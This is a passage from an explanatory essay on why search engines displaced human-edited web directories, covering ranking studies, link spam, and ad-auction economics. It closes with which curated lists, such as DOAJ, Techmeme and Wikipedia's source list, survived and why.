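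Algorithmic search therefore replaced editors as guides for readers but still used their links as evidence for ranking pages. Search engines didn't have to ask or pay the editors, and a reader could benefit from a list of chess links without seeing it. Much of the evidence also came from people who weren't formal editors and had linked to something they liked. Google could combine millions of these decisions, most of which no directory had collected.

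In March 2000 Google openly combined the two methods when it announced a directory that used the Open Directory's 1.5 million listings but ordered the sites in each category by PageRank instead of alphabetically (Google, 2000). A bar beside each site showed its score. Google's version also let people search the full content of the sites in a category, not just their titles and descriptions. Someone could go to the chess category, type "castle out of check" and find the club.

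Ordinary Google results also began to show matching directory categories. A search for the programmer Eric Raymond brought up a link to the category on open-source software advocacy. According to Salon's *Google* (2000), Google picked the Open Directory partly because it was free, but decisively because it could potentially grow as fast as the web. Brin expected people to search first and then use the directory to browse nearby, so the directory only had to be accurate around the place where the reader landed and no longer needed to be complete or easy to navigate from the top.

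Some people suspected that Google favoured Yahoo's directory in its ordinary results. Livingston (2000), in *Did Google give Yahoo a boost?*, reported on a study in which Yahoo's directory pages had risen sharply in Google's rankings, above those of better directories. A few months earlier, Yahoo had announced that it would use Google for many of its users' searches. A Google spokesman denied that the deal had led to a deliberate boost. Outsiders couldn't check this using the published formula, because they had neither Google's full record of links nor the rest of its ranking method. A site owner who suspected bias in a directory could at least ask which editor had made the decision.

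### Testing software against editors

The IBM group wanted to know whether software could produce lists as good as Yahoo's. Its system, ARC, sent a topic to AltaVista, took 200 of the results, and added every page within two links of them, which gave between a few hundred and 3,000 pages. ARC then scored these pages as hubs and authorities, giving extra weight to links with the topic's name in or near them, and listed the top 15 of each with no human filtering.

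Volunteers compared ARC's lists with those of Yahoo and Infoseek, a service that used both people and software. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose 28 topics, including cheese, the Gulf war and Zen Buddhism. The volunteers spent 15 to 30 minutes exploring a topic from the three lists and scored each list out of ten for accuracy, for coverage and overall. They returned 54 sets of scores on 27 of the topics. On average, they rated ARC about the same as Infoseek and somewhat below Yahoo. ARC's weakest point was coverage. ARC did relatively well on cheese, alcoholism and Zen Buddhism, and badly on affirmative action and mutual funds, for which people had already made many careful lists by hand.

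Each topic had only two reviews, so the results for single topics mean little. The researchers also let the volunteers see which source each list came from, because hiding the sources would have removed Yahoo's and Infoseek's layout and notes on each site. The comments suggest that these features mattered. The most common request was for better presentation, such as a line or two about each site and the topic's place in a tree of categories, which directory editors spent their time providing.

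In a later study of an improved system, Clever, the IBM group hid from the raters which system each page came from. For each of 26 broad topics, it mixed ten pages from AltaVista, ten from Clever and ten from the matching Yahoo category. Then 37 people, none of them experts on the topics, rated pages as bad, fair, good or fantastic, giving 1,369 ratings. Clever scored higher than Yahoo on 13 topics, Yahoo scored higher on 5, and they were about equal on the other 8. AltaVista, which relied on matching words, didn't come first on any topic.

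The result against AltaVista is strong evidence for using links, at least on broad topics. The result against Yahoo is weaker because the test compared Clever's ten highest-ranked pages with ten picked at random from Yahoo's category. Yahoo listed sites alphabetically, so the researchers had no top ten to take, but an editor who had to pick the ten best might have done better than chance. The test also removed Yahoo's descriptions, so it shows only that software could choose good pages, which was part of what a directory did.

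Software also needed much less labour. The IBM group used Clever to fill category trees with more than a thousand topics. A person spent about seven seconds per topic when typing only a query, and about three minutes when also giving examples of good pages. Users judged 8% more of the pages to be good when the person had given examples. At three minutes each, the Open Directory's 240,000 categories of mid-2000 would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 33 minutes for each of its 22,000 editors. This comparison is rough because Clever was designed for broad topics, and many of those categories held only a handful of sites. Once someone had described a topic, the software could also refresh its list every night, while an editor would have had to revisit the sites.

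*Experiments in Social Data Mining* (Amento, Terveen and colleagues, 2003) tested whether the more elaborate formulas ranked sites better than simpler ones. The researchers took sites from Yahoo's categories for three television programmes and two musical acts, including *The Simpsons* and Tori Amos, and paid people who knew the subjects well to rate 204 of the sites from 1 to 7. A site counted as good if most of its three or four raters gave it at least a 5, and about 32% met that standard. The researchers then ranked the sites by various measures and looked at the top five for each topic, or 25 sites in all.

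| Measure | Good sites among the 25 |
|---|---|
| Number of sites linking to it | 19 |
| PageRank | 18 |
| Kleinberg's authority score | 18 |
| Number of pages on the site | 18 |
| Similarity of its text to the topic | 11 |
| Expected from a random choice | 8 |

In Amento and colleagues' experiment, links were a much better guide to quality than words were. But PageRank did no better than a plain count of links, and counting a site's pages worked about as well. Amento and colleagues suspected that a site's size reflects how much effort its owner has made. They also suggested that PageRank and Kleinberg's method may have added so little because all the sites came from Yahoo, where an editor had already removed anything irrelevant. These more complicated methods may be more useful on the open web, where a page can have many links but be irrelevant to the query. The experiment therefore tested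 how well the methods ranked sites that people had already selected, which is the kind of ranking Google Directory offered.

In a related experiment, 40 people had 45 minutes to choose the 15 best sites on one of the same topics. Half used Yahoo's listings. The others used a program called TopicShop, which showed the same sites with link counts, page counts and small pictures. On average, the Yahoo group found 4.5 of the experts' top 15 sites and took 53 minutes, which was over the limit. The TopicShop group found 7.4 and took 38 minutes. The pictures and layout may explain part of the difference, but Yahoo's users asked for some sign of how popular each site was.

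Only one of these research projects compared Google with Yahoo's directory directly. It appeared first as *Interactive Internet search* (2000) and then as a journal article, *Web searching* (Dennis, Bruza and McArthur, 2002). People looked for information with Google, with Yahoo's directory, and with a third tool that suggested better search phrases. The researchers timed each stage, had independent judges assess the relevance of the documents people opened, and measured mental effort by having people keep track of digits while they searched. Searching with the directory took longer than with Google, and the documents people opened were no more relevant.

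This is probably the best clue to why people switched. Editors' choices should have been the directory's great advantage, and if they didn't lead readers to more relevant pages, few readers would want to spend extra time clicking through categories. But none of the studies recorded which service people chose in ordinary life or why, and they leave out price, habit and which search box was on the reader's start page. ARC and Clever were also research systems with broad topics to cover, which suited directories much better than a narrow question about one rule of chess would have.

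They also don't show that people disliked categories. *Bringing Order to the Web*, a 2000 study by Chen and Dumais, used software to sort search results into an existing set of categories. People did better with the sorted results than with a ranked list, and liked them much more. However, they still began by typing a query, and software rather than human editors did the sorting.

### Link spam

Ranking by links was supposed to make search engines harder to cheat. A shop could fill its own page with popular words more easily than it could get strangers to link to it. Chris Tolles of the Open Directory told Salon that an industry had grown up to push sites higher in search results, and that Google's technology could "route around" it.

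The formula can be exploited because every page starts with 0.15, even if nobody has any reason to read it. If the shop's owner makes 100 such pages and links them all to the shop, its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × (100 × 0.15), or 12.9, while the castling page got 1.36 from a respected list. If the shop also links back to all 100 pages, its score rises to about 46, still without a recommendation from anyone outside the shop. Links created to deceive a ranking formula are called link spam, and a network of pages like this one is a link farm.

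Researchers found partial defences. Amento and colleagues describe one by Krishna Bharat and Monika Henzinger, who divided one link's worth of credit among all the links from one host to the same page. If the 100 pages were on one host, their links would then count as one. The owner could respond by spreading the pages over many hosts, which costs more but isn't hard for a business that stands to gain from it.

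Brin and Page also suggested giving the starting score only to one chosen page, or a group of them, instead of to every page on the web. The shop's 100 pages would then start with no score and have none to pass on unless links from a chosen page led to them. Brin and Page thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system on purpose. But someone would have to do an editor's job of choosing the starting pages and checking that they still deserved the score.

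Link spam also gave people new reasons to get their sites listed in directories. Many other sites copied the Open Directory's listings, so one entry could bring a site many links. An editor who accepted a friend's shop could improve its position in Google as well as in the directory.

PageRank worked because people had linked to pages for their own reasons, mostly without thinking about search engines. Once site owners knew that links affected their position in search results, they began to buy, sell and trade them. This problem was harder than link farms, and even a perfect filter for link farms would not have solved it. A chess player with a popular page of links could now ask for money before linking to a chess club's site, and a crawler would record the same link whether or not the club had paid.

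## How money and distribution favoured search over directories

In February 1999, while site owners were learning to buy and sell links, Yahoo began offering online shops a faster review by its editors for $199. InternetNews' *Yahoo! Offers to Speed Reviews for Fee* reported that Yahoo promised only to look at the site sooner and might still reject it. Webmasters had lobbied for such a fee because they were tired of waiting.

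In November 2000 Yahoo made a fee compulsory for new sites in its commercial categories. ClickZ's *The Impact of Yahoo!'s Annual Listing Fee* explains that sites submitted from 28 December 2001 had to pay $299 every year instead of once. Yahoo accepted the vast majority of sites that paid. Noncommercial sites, such as a chess club's, could still be submitted for free, but a shop selling chess sets had to keep paying to stay listed.

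ClickZ thought this rule made the directory more like the yellow pages, since an editor would normally keep an important site whether or not its owner paid. It expected readers to notice little difference, because large businesses could afford the fee and Google's results would fill any gaps. Older listings were exempt, which annoyed newcomers. In the webmasters' forum thread *Grandfathered local Yahoo directory listings*, Learning Curve (2002) refused to pay $299 to join 88 local estate agents, most of whom had probably paid nothing that year.

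### Selling clicks by auction

GoTo, a search engine that opened in June 1998, charged advertisers only when someone clicked on their listings. Advertisers bid on search phrases, and GoTo listed them in order of their bids. The company, which renamed itself Overture in October 2001, supplied paid listings to many other companies' sites. It employed editors to check that each advertisement suited the search phrase.

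4specs' *November 2002 Newsletter* (2002) describes one of these auctions. The top three bids for "construction specifications" were 41 cents, 40 cents and 6 cents a click. Each advertiser paid one cent more than the next-highest bid, so the first paid 41 cents and the second paid 7.

Such large gaps encouraged advertisers to bid strategically. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) showed that bidding a click's full value is not generally the best strategy in this kind of auction. Suppose a click was worth 50 cents to the top bidder, and that first place brought 100 clicks and second place 80. In first place, the bidder would pay 41 cents a click and make a profit of $9. If the bidder cut the bid to 39 cents, they would drop to second place, pay 7 cents a click and make $34.40.

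Overture's revenue rose from $0.8 million in 1998 to $103 million in 2000 and $668 million in 2002, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2003). In 2002, the number of advertisers grew from about 53,000 to 80,000, paid clicks rose from 1.4 billion to 2.2 billion, and the average price per click rose from 20 to 31 cents. That year's revenue came to about $8,300 for each advertiser Overture had at year-end. Yahoo charged each newly listed shop the same $299 a year, regardless of how many customers the listing brought.

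Google began selling advertisements beside its results in 2000. The National Research Council reports that Google at first charged for the top advertisements by the number of times it showed them, and for those at the side by the click. It later charged for all of them by the click and chose the top ones by performance as well as price. Performance matters under this system because Google earns nothing from an advertisement until somebody clicks on it. If one person in 100 clicks on an advertisement priced at 40 cents a click, it earns an average of 0.4 cents each time it appears. An advertisement priced at 20 cents a click earns twice as much if four people in 100 click on it.

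Overture sued Google in April 2002 for infringing its patent on bidding for position, and Google denied infringing it. By January 2003 each company supplied the advertisements for nearly 47% of paid searches in the United States.

### Why search revenue grew with use

Suppose a directory has 10,000 sites that each pay $299 a year. A search engine shows ads that people click in 5% of searches, and each click earns 31 cents, Overture's average. For simplicity, the price and the click rate stay the same as use grows, and the search engine keeps all the money.

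| Searches or directory lookups a year | Directory's revenue | Search engine's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $2.99 million | $1.55 million |
| 200 million | $2.99 million | $3.10 million |
| 1 billion | $2.99 million | $15.5 million |

The directory earns more at first, but its revenue doesn't change when its readers look things up more often. To match the search engine's revenue at a billion searches, it would need nearly 52,000 paying sites, and editors would have to review the 42,000 new ones. The search engine needs more computers to handle the extra searches, but no one has to review more sites.

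Directories can also earn more as their traffic grows. They can attract more paying sites, raise their fees, as Yahoo did, or sell advertising, such as the prominent positions Yahoo sold within its categories. But someone browsing a directory's chess category might want rules, a club or a tournament, whereas someone who types "buy wooden chess set" into a search engine has said what they want to buy. Ad clicks from that query can also help pay for answering "castle out of check", which few advertisers would bid on.

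Yahoo (2003) reported revenue of $953 million for 2002, of which 14%, or about $133 million, came from Overture. All its listings brought in $93.6 million, including $64.5 million from HotJobs, a recruitment site it had just bought. That leaves about $29 million for the directory and for car and property advertisements together. Yahoo may have counted some directory fees under its services for small businesses, so $29 million isn't a firm upper limit. The accounts also include hardly any yearly renewals, because the first fell due only in the last days of 2002. Even so, directory fees would have had to be several times larger than $29 million to match the income from Overture.

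### Yahoo's turn to search

Yahoo became a portal, a site that offers many services from one front page, in the late 1990s. By 2002 it had email, news, share prices, auctions, games and a dating service. Banner advertisers paid each time someone saw their advertisements, so Yahoo earned more when visitors stayed on its pages, but search sent them to other sites. Poynter (2003) thought Yahoo's maps, shopping and yellow pages had led it to play down search.

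Yahoo therefore bought its crawler results from other companies and used them mainly when its own directory had no match. Search Engine Land lists Yahoo's suppliers, in order, as Open Text, AltaVista, Inktomi and Google. Yahoo replaced Inktomi with Google in 2000, citing Google's wider range and better ranking. Google had fully indexed 512 million pages, compared with about 110 million for Inktomi, according to Linux Today's *Yahoo drops Inktomi search engine for Google*.

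The advertising market then collapsed. Yahoo's revenue from advertising and related services fell by 42% in 2001, from $988 million to $571 million, and the average price of an advertisement seen or clicked fell by about 65%. That year, Yahoo began showing Overture's paid listings in its search results. An earlier Yahoo annual report describes a results page with matches from the directory, results from Google and advertisements from Overture. Yahoo was therefore earning money from search auctions before it demoted its editors' listings.

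Yahoo demoted its directory in October 2002, when it renewed its contract with Google. Until then, a popular search such as "cars" had generally brought up sites from the directory on the first page. Yahoo then combined its listings with Google's, which supplied most of the results. ClickZ's *Yahoo! Renews With Google, Changes Results* argued that dropping Google would have been risky, because some people thought of Google as a synonym for search and might have concluded that Yahoo had put money ahead of relevance.

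Some people who had paid for directory listings felt cheated. Heilman (2002), in *Google & Yahoo*, complained that a site that had paid a $300 submission fee and held a good position in Yahoo now had to compete in the same results as on Google. The fee had paid for a review and a directory listing, but Yahoo could decide how many people saw the listing.

Yahoo paid Google far less for search results than it earned from Overture's advertisements, which brought in $133 million for Yahoo in 2002. The National Research Council says that Yahoo paid Google $7.2 million that year, but it cites a document from March 2002, so the payment probably covers 2001. But Yahoo depended on a competitor for its results and had to share its search advertising revenue with Overture.

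Yahoo completed its purchase of Inktomi in March 2003 and bought Overture later that year. Overture had just acquired AltaVista and AllTheWeb, so Yahoo now owned two of its four former suppliers. eWeek's *Yahoo Search Results Start the Switch, Experts Say* reported that Yahoo was testing Inktomi's results on the public by February 2004. Yahoo stopped using Google's results in March. Some sites in Inktomi's index had paid for inclusion, so Yahoo still charged site owners, but now for a place in a crawler's index.

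Advertising also made search results worse in some ways. When Poynter's reviewer typed "Starbucks" into Yahoo in April 2003, sponsored listings pushed Starbucks down the page. Yahoo's *What are Sponsor Matches?* says the company kept paid listings apart from its other results, but readers still had to scroll past the paid ones.

### Paying for a place in front of readers

A search company could also use its advertising revenue to reach more people. Overture paid $385 million, or 58% of its 2002 revenue, to the sites and browser companies that showed its listings or sent it visitors. That was about 17 cents for every paid click. Microsoft and Yahoo together supplied about 60% of its revenue, so Overture was vulnerable if either left. It lost its American search agreement with AOL during 2002, and by January 2003 AOL was showing Google's advertisements for a share of the revenue.

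Advertisements paid a company more when it sent them more clicks. A directory that charged $299 a year for a listing had no comparable income from each extra search. The Open Directory's free listings cost other companies less than a search engine did, but earned them nothing. Several companies showed both listings and advertisements, but they had more to gain from putting the advertisements first.

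A prominent position was valuable because many people kept using the same search engine or directory. In a survey of about 1,400 internet users in spring 2002, cited by the National Research Council, 52% generally did so. Yahoo had lost such a position in December 1995, when Infoseek replaced it as the default search service of Netscape, then the leading browser.

### Why directories lasted so long

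Yahoo's directory survived twelve years after the switch, partly because it still brought in some money. Techdirt's *Who Needs A Directory When Search Is Powerful (And Profitable)?* said in March 2003 that many people wondered why Yahoo kept it, other than to collect fees from sites that felt they had to be listed.

Many site owners, though, wanted a link from Yahoo's directory mainly because it could raise their position in Google's results. Learning Curve, who refused to join the 88 estate agents, had looked up the PageRank of that category's page and found that it was zero. The directory was now partly selling influence over Google's rankings, and Google could change its formula whenever it liked.

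Google increasingly discounted links that site owners had bought or arranged, and in April 2012 its Penguin update demoted sites that used such links to manipulate its rankings. Demand for Yahoo's listings had already weakened. Search Engine Roundtable's *26% Say They Would Pay For A Yahoo Directory Listing* (2012) recalls that site owners thought the $299 link worth buying in 2006 but were less sure by 2008. In its 2012 poll, 26% said they would still buy one and 52% said they wouldn't. Respondents were self-selected readers, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but the decline in interest fits other evidence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Directory Renewals Going Completely Free?* (March 2009) reported that Yahoo had stopped charging some paying sites and left their listings up.

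Yahoo announced the end of its directory in September 2014, in a short paragraph of a post that also covered two other closures. The company had already replaced its own search technology with Microsoft's. The directory's remaining advertisers would move to a new service.

AOL closed the Open Directory, by then called DMOZ, in March 2017. A February notice gave 14 March as the closing date, but the site went offline on 17 March, and its editors put a copy online the same day. SEO Book's *DMOZ Shut Down* argues that companies with shrinking advertising revenue couldn't justify a project that needed so much labour and earned nothing. It also attributes the closure to Google's better filtering of links and to the directory's practice of listing whole sites when readers wanted pages. These are the opinions of a writer on search marketing, but they fit what happened to Yahoo's directory, which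 closed even though it earned money.

### Better results, better revenue or better placement

Google's better results best explain why Yahoo first turned to it. In 2000 Google had only just started selling advertisements, while GoTo was already earning $103 million a year. If Yahoo had mainly wanted advertising revenue, GoTo would have been the obvious partner. Yahoo chose Google, citing the size of its index and the quality of its ranking.

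Revenue explains more from 2001 onwards, including Yahoo's deal with Overture and its later heavy spending on search companies. It doesn't fully explain why Yahoo put Google's results ahead of its editors' listings in October 2002, because Overture's advertisements could appear above either. But if the editors' listings led people to use Google instead, Yahoo would lose the advertising clicks as well. Each search Yahoo kept was now worth more, which gave it a financial reason to show better results.

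Distribution is the weakest explanation for the fall of directories. Yahoo's directory had one of the best positions on the web, on a site that 48% of American internet users searched at least once in December 2000, compared with 5.8% for Google's own site. Yahoo gave Google access to that audience and later made its own editors' listings less prominent. Losing Netscape's default position in 1995 hadn't stopped Yahoo's growth. Distribution does help explain which search companies prospered after search replaced directories, as Overture's dependence on Microsoft and Yahoo suggests.

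The strongest evidence about default placement comes from a much later period. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, other browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the exclusive default. Google paid $26.3 billion for this in 2021, and about half of all searches in the United States went through the defaults covered by these contracts. Most people left the default alone, and Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it was the default. Mehta also accepted that Google was the best search engine available. The contracts protected Google against other search engines, long after directories had stopped being serious competitors.

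## Where human curation survived

General web directories had lost most of their readers long before AOL closed DMOZ in 2017, but people kept compiling other kinds of lists. In 2005 the National Research Council found hundreds of general and specialised directories on the web, and even directories of directories. Some edited lists are still growing, though others have closed despite equally careful editing.

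### Five possible conditions

Suppose a national chess federation keeps a list of its 400 clubs. The list has a clear limit because only member clubs can be on it. The club secretaries who send in the details also use the list to arrange matches. Each club wants its entry to be right, since a wrong address would send new members to the wrong hall.

Other lists survive for different reasons. A chess player choosing among hundreds of books on openings may want one trusted coach's picks. A hospital needs people to check its list of approved drugs because a mistake could kill a patient. These examples suggest five conditions that might keep a human-edited list in use: a small or bounded set of items, members who both make and use the list, owners who want accurate entries, readers who value someone's judgement, and a risk of serious harm from errors.

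The National Research Council made the case for having people curate material they use themselves. Labeling web pages by hand requires deciding who will write the labels, why they would bother and how others will use them. The council thought these questions were easiest to settle within a community. Seismologists, for example, had built a shared store of data with its own system of labels. Because they relied on the labels in their work, they had a reason to keep them accurate and pay for their upkeep, unlike site owners who filled their metatags with popular words.

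The council used the yellow pages as its model for owners who want to be listed. Businesses ask to be in the book, generally choose their own headings and have considerable control over how their entries look. The council argued that support from such owners could solve two problems with directories, the labour they need and their difficulty keeping up with changes.

But an owner who wants to be found doesn't necessarily want an accurate entry. Some shops, for example, paid Yahoo for a listing to improve their Google ranking. Owners have more reason to be accurate if a false entry would hurt them or if somebody checks.

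### Techmeme's editors and software

Techmeme, a technology news page that Gabe Rivera started in 2005, relied on software alone until it hired its first editor in 2008. Search Engine Land's *Techmeme Now Deploys Human Editing Of News* quotes Rivera's explanation that "automated news doesn't quite work". The software was too slow, grouped stories badly and had trouble identifying the original report.

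Techmeme still relies heavily on software, which scans news sites for the articles that a chosen set of sites link to most. Once an article has enough links, Techmeme features it, according to an interview with Rivera quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). Like Google, Techmeme uses links, but it counts links from sources it has picked and needs only the day's news. According to Pixel Envy's *Techmeme is Turning Twenty*, which quotes the same interview, the editors write the headlines and approve the social media posts that the software suggests. When a company's announcement leads to many similar reports, they also choose the one that has started the most interesting discussion.

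Editors can also notice when a popular story is out of date. *Techmeme* (2012), a German blog post, quotes a 2012 interview in which Rivera said that newer reports can quickly overtake an article even if it has a million links. Link counts can't show this, because the old links remain after the facts change.

Techmeme posts few enough headlines for people to handle, about 50 a day according to *How to contact Techmeme about news* (Rivera, 2025). On its tenth anniversary, Techmeme said it had editors working nearly around the clock, but usually only one at a time. If that is still true, an editor has to post about one headline every half hour.

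Publishers want to be on Techmeme because it sends them visitors. Many news sites now block unfamiliar crawlers to keep out AI companies, and some have blocked Techmeme's by accident. Rivera says publishers are usually horrified to find out and soon fix it. Techmeme sells advertisements, often to senior people in technology companies who read the site. Rivera said its traffic rose 25% in 2025 and thought interest in AI was the likely cause.

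Techmeme's success is weaker evidence for human editors than it appears, because Rivera also runs memeorandum, a similar page for American politics, without editors. In 2015 Techmeme said it would not rely less on editors until robots could write hit songs and screenplays. Ten years later, Rivera planned to use more AI and hoped language models would help the company cover more subjects.

### Votes on Hacker News and rules on Wikipedia

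Hacker News, a forum that the start-up investor Y Combinator opened in 2007, has no editors choosing each headline. Readers submit links and vote on them, and the front page shows 30 at a time. In a version of the code that Y Combinator published, the basic score was:

(votes − 1) ÷ (hours since submission + 2)^1.8

A link with 101 votes after ten hours scores 1.14, while one with only 11 votes after an hour scores 1.38 and ranks higher. The formula lets newer links replace older ones without anyone having to remove them. Readers can also flag bad submissions, and moderators can push a link down or give an overlooked one a second chance.

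The people who vote also read the page, so they suffer if they fill it with junk. Some still have a reason to cheat. A founder might ask friends to vote for a new product, for example, so moderators have to watch for this. Reddit also uses votes, but divides its users into many thousands of communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In September 2025, Rivera still named both forums among the places people in the technology industry go for more detail after reading Techmeme.

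Wikipedia's editors write articles and also choose sources. Its rules require that readers be able to check claims against reliable published sources. When editors keep arguing about the same publication, they record the outcome on a shared list that rates publications from generally reliable to unusable for almost any purpose. In 2017 editors of the English-language Wikipedia decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* as a source in most cases.

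The English-language Wikipedia passed seven million articles in May 2025, but its shared list of rated sources covers only several hundred publications. Editors keep the list manageable by ruling on sources that people repeatedly dispute and leaving the rest to whoever is working on an article. They don't need cooperation from publishers, who may strongly object to a poor rating. Editors use the list whenever they argue over a citation, and they will need it even if AI summaries reduce visits to Wikipedia.

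### A directory of academic journals

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) is closer to the old web directories. It lists academic journals that anyone can read for free, and journals apply to join. A staff member or trained volunteer checks each journal's peer review, copyright and licensing terms, and a managing editor makes the final decision. Bailey's paper *DOAJ's Role in Supporting Trust in Scholarly Journals* quotes the directory's own statement that it accepts only 24% of applications the first time. Many rejected journals improve their procedures on the reviewers' advice and apply again.

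The Open Directory gave no such advice to the site owners it rejected. A journal has more to gain from reapplying than most websites did, because authors and libraries use DOAJ to check whether a journal is genuine. An author who picks a fake one may pay a fee for a publication that nobody respects.

The number of journals is also limited. DOAJ passed 20,000 journals in 2023, and its *Sustainability and Fundraising Update 2025* (2025) reports growth of about 1,500 a year. At that pace, DOAJ would take about 13 years to double from 20,000, whereas the web of the late 1990s doubled in ten months. Infra Finder, a catalogue of services for researchers, reports that more than 100 volunteers review applications to DOAJ. That is no more than 15 extra journals a year for each volunteer, though they also review the applications that fail.

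This growth puts pressure on the directory, which received a record number of applications in 2024 and has to keep checking journals it has already accepted. LaLIST's *Science ouverte* (2025) quotes the directory's description of itself as a small team that has no grant funding and depends on money from its community. The directory was still active in May 2026, when it published its highlights of the previous year (DOAJ, 2026).

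### What became of DMOZ

Volunteers reopened DMOZ as Curlie in 2018. Curlie's *General FAQs* describes its editors as "Web searchers creating a directory for other Web searchers", which sounds like the council's community of people who both make and use a list. But an editor who knows about chess problems needs a directory's chess category less than a beginner does, and most beginners now use a search engine.

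The size of the directory is still a problem. In February 2014 DMOZ reported 4.26 million sites, down from an earlier count of 5.31 million. Search Engine Roundtable's *DMOZ Drops Over 1 Million Sites From Directory* (2014) noted that nobody had announced the change and that it might have been a glitch. At one minute per site, looking at all 4.26 million sites once would take one person about 71,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work.

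Some newer directories are much smaller. Language Hat's *Two Web Directories* lists several, including ooh.directory, which had 2,433 blogs. At about a minute per blog, one person could look at all of them in about 41 hours. Another, Bubbles, covered 5,054 personal blogs and ranked them by votes and freshness, much as Hacker News ranks links.

Curlie's volunteers are still working, and one of its pages for editors was updated in February 2026. OpenWebSearch.eu, a European project to build a web index that any search engine can use, has added Curlie's categories to its index. It now also uses Curlie's choices to find good sites and decide where to send its crawlers. Brin and Page valued a link from Yahoo for much the same reason in 1998. Curlie has survived partly as a source of data for software, a use that doesn't depend on many people browsing it.

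### Lists that closed

Intute shared many of DOAJ's strengths. Subject specialists at British universities chose and described websites for students and researchers, and the catalogue held more than 100,000 entries. Its readers wanted expert judgement, and a student who relied on a bad source could lose marks. But JISC, the public body that paid for it, withdrew its main funding in 2010, and staff stopped maintaining the catalogue in July 2011.

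Intute's subject was the whole academic web, which had no clear limit. The owners of most websites it listed had never applied to join and wouldn't have noticed if their sites had been left out. Students could also find many of the sites through Google. When JISC stopped paying, no large group of owners or users had enough reason to take over the cost.

Mahalo tried to compete directly with search engines. Jason Calacanis, an internet entrepreneur, launched it in 2007 with pages of hand-picked links for popular searches, initially aiming to cover 10,000 search terms. Because the set was limited, editors could spend more time on each page than the Open Directory's volunteers could. But Google also answered popular searches best, because it had plenty of links to use for them.

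Mahalo also depended on Google for many of its visitors. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote sites with thin or low-quality pages. Mahalo lost much of its traffic, cut staff and moved into instructional videos. So a list that stays small can still fail if readers can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

Several other directories closed despite having a clear audience. Yahoo Kids listed sites for children, who could be harmed by a bad link, and it closed in April 2013. The Internet Public Library, which librarians edited, closed in June 2015. Anime Web Turnpike, a directory of sites about Japanese animation, had a narrow subject and enthusiastic readers but no longer exists.

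### Which conditions mattered

The table compares eight of these projects. The entries are judgements, and someone else might reasonably change a few of them.

| Project | Manageable number of items | Makers also use it | Owners want accurate entries | Readers value the judgement | Errors are costly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techmeme | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Traffic grew in 2025 |
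| Hacker News | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Active |
| Wikipedia's source list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Active |
| DOAJ | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Growing |
| Curlie | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Active, partly as data for software |
| Intute | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Closed in 2011 |
| Mahalo | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Gave up hand-built search pages |
| Yahoo Kids | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Closed in 2013 |

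A manageable workload comes closest to being necessary for human curation to survive. Techmeme, Hacker News, DOAJ and Wikipedia's source list all limit how much people have to judge, though in different ways. The collection can still be very large, as Wikipedia's is. Curlie is the exception, but nobody expects it to cover the web any more.

When the work is unpaid, it helps greatly if the people who make a list also use it. This is the clearest difference between Wikipedia's source list, which its editors use themselves, and Intute, whose paid staff worked mainly for other people. Having publication owners who want their entries to be accurate matters most where editors rely on applications, as at DOAJ. Techmeme could probably manage without publishers' tips, but not if every publisher blocked its crawler.

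A curated list needs someone who benefits enough to pay for it, such as Techmeme's advertisers or the institutions that support DOAJ. Readers may want a careful list because they trust the curator's judgement or because errors would do harm, but their interest doesn't supply the money or labour to maintain one. Both reasons applied to Yahoo Kids and, to some extent, to Intute, yet both services closed.

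The surviving lists also offer something a search engine doesn't easily replace. Someone who opens Techmeme wants to know what happened today and may not know what to search for. A librarian who looks up a journal in DOAJ wants to know whether somebody has checked it, and the journal's own website can't settle that. Mahalo, by contrast, offered better answers to ordinary searches, where Google was strongest. Eight cases picked for their differences can't prove a rule, but they count against the idea that readers will always pay for human taste.

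### Editors against an algorithm

The cases can't show how well people choose compared with software, because the projects differ in many other ways. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) gives better evidence, from a large experiment at a German news site. The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018. The site had more than 20 million visitors a month and no paywall, and it earned most of its money from advertising.

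Editors chose and ordered about 80 articles for the home page. On each visit, the researchers randomly gave the reader either the editors' order or a version that kept the top three articles but let an algorithm change the fourth. The algorithm used the reader's past clicks and what other readers were clicking on at the time to predict which kind of story that reader was most likely to open. It then moved an article of that kind up to fourth place, typically from about ten places lower.

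| Comparison | Clicks on fourth place with the algorithm, relative to the editors |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all visits | 1.1% lower |
| Average when comparing each reader's own visits | About 4% higher |
| Readers with about 50 earlier visits | 18.5% higher |
| Six days when the algorithm had no fresh personal data | 11% lower |

The two averages differ because the algorithm had no data on people making their first visit. Readers who came only once made up about 20% of the sample. They count in the simple average but not in the comparison of the same person's visits under both systems. The editors did better for readers with up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from about five. Beyond 50 visits, more data made little difference.

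The six bad days happened by accident, because a programmer had fixed the year as 2017 in the code. From 1 to 6 January 2018, the algorithm couldn't load new information about readers, and it did worse each day. It did better with readers for whom it had many earlier clicks, but the old information didn't fully make up for the missing new information.

Editors also did better on days with surprising news, such as developments in forming Germany's coalition government or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. They could see that a story was important before many people had clicked on it. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* (2023), a press release about the published study, adds that experienced editors did better than less experienced ones. In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editors and software could raise clicks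 by up to 13%.

These results are strong evidence about clicks, since the experiment was randomized and covered millions of visits, but weaker evidence about replacing editors. The algorithm chose only from articles that editors had already put on the home page, just as PageRank did well on sites that Yahoo's editors had already picked. The algorithm also controlled just one position, which received about 3% of the site's clicks, so a 4% rise there is about 0.1% of all clicks, leaving aside any effect on other articles.

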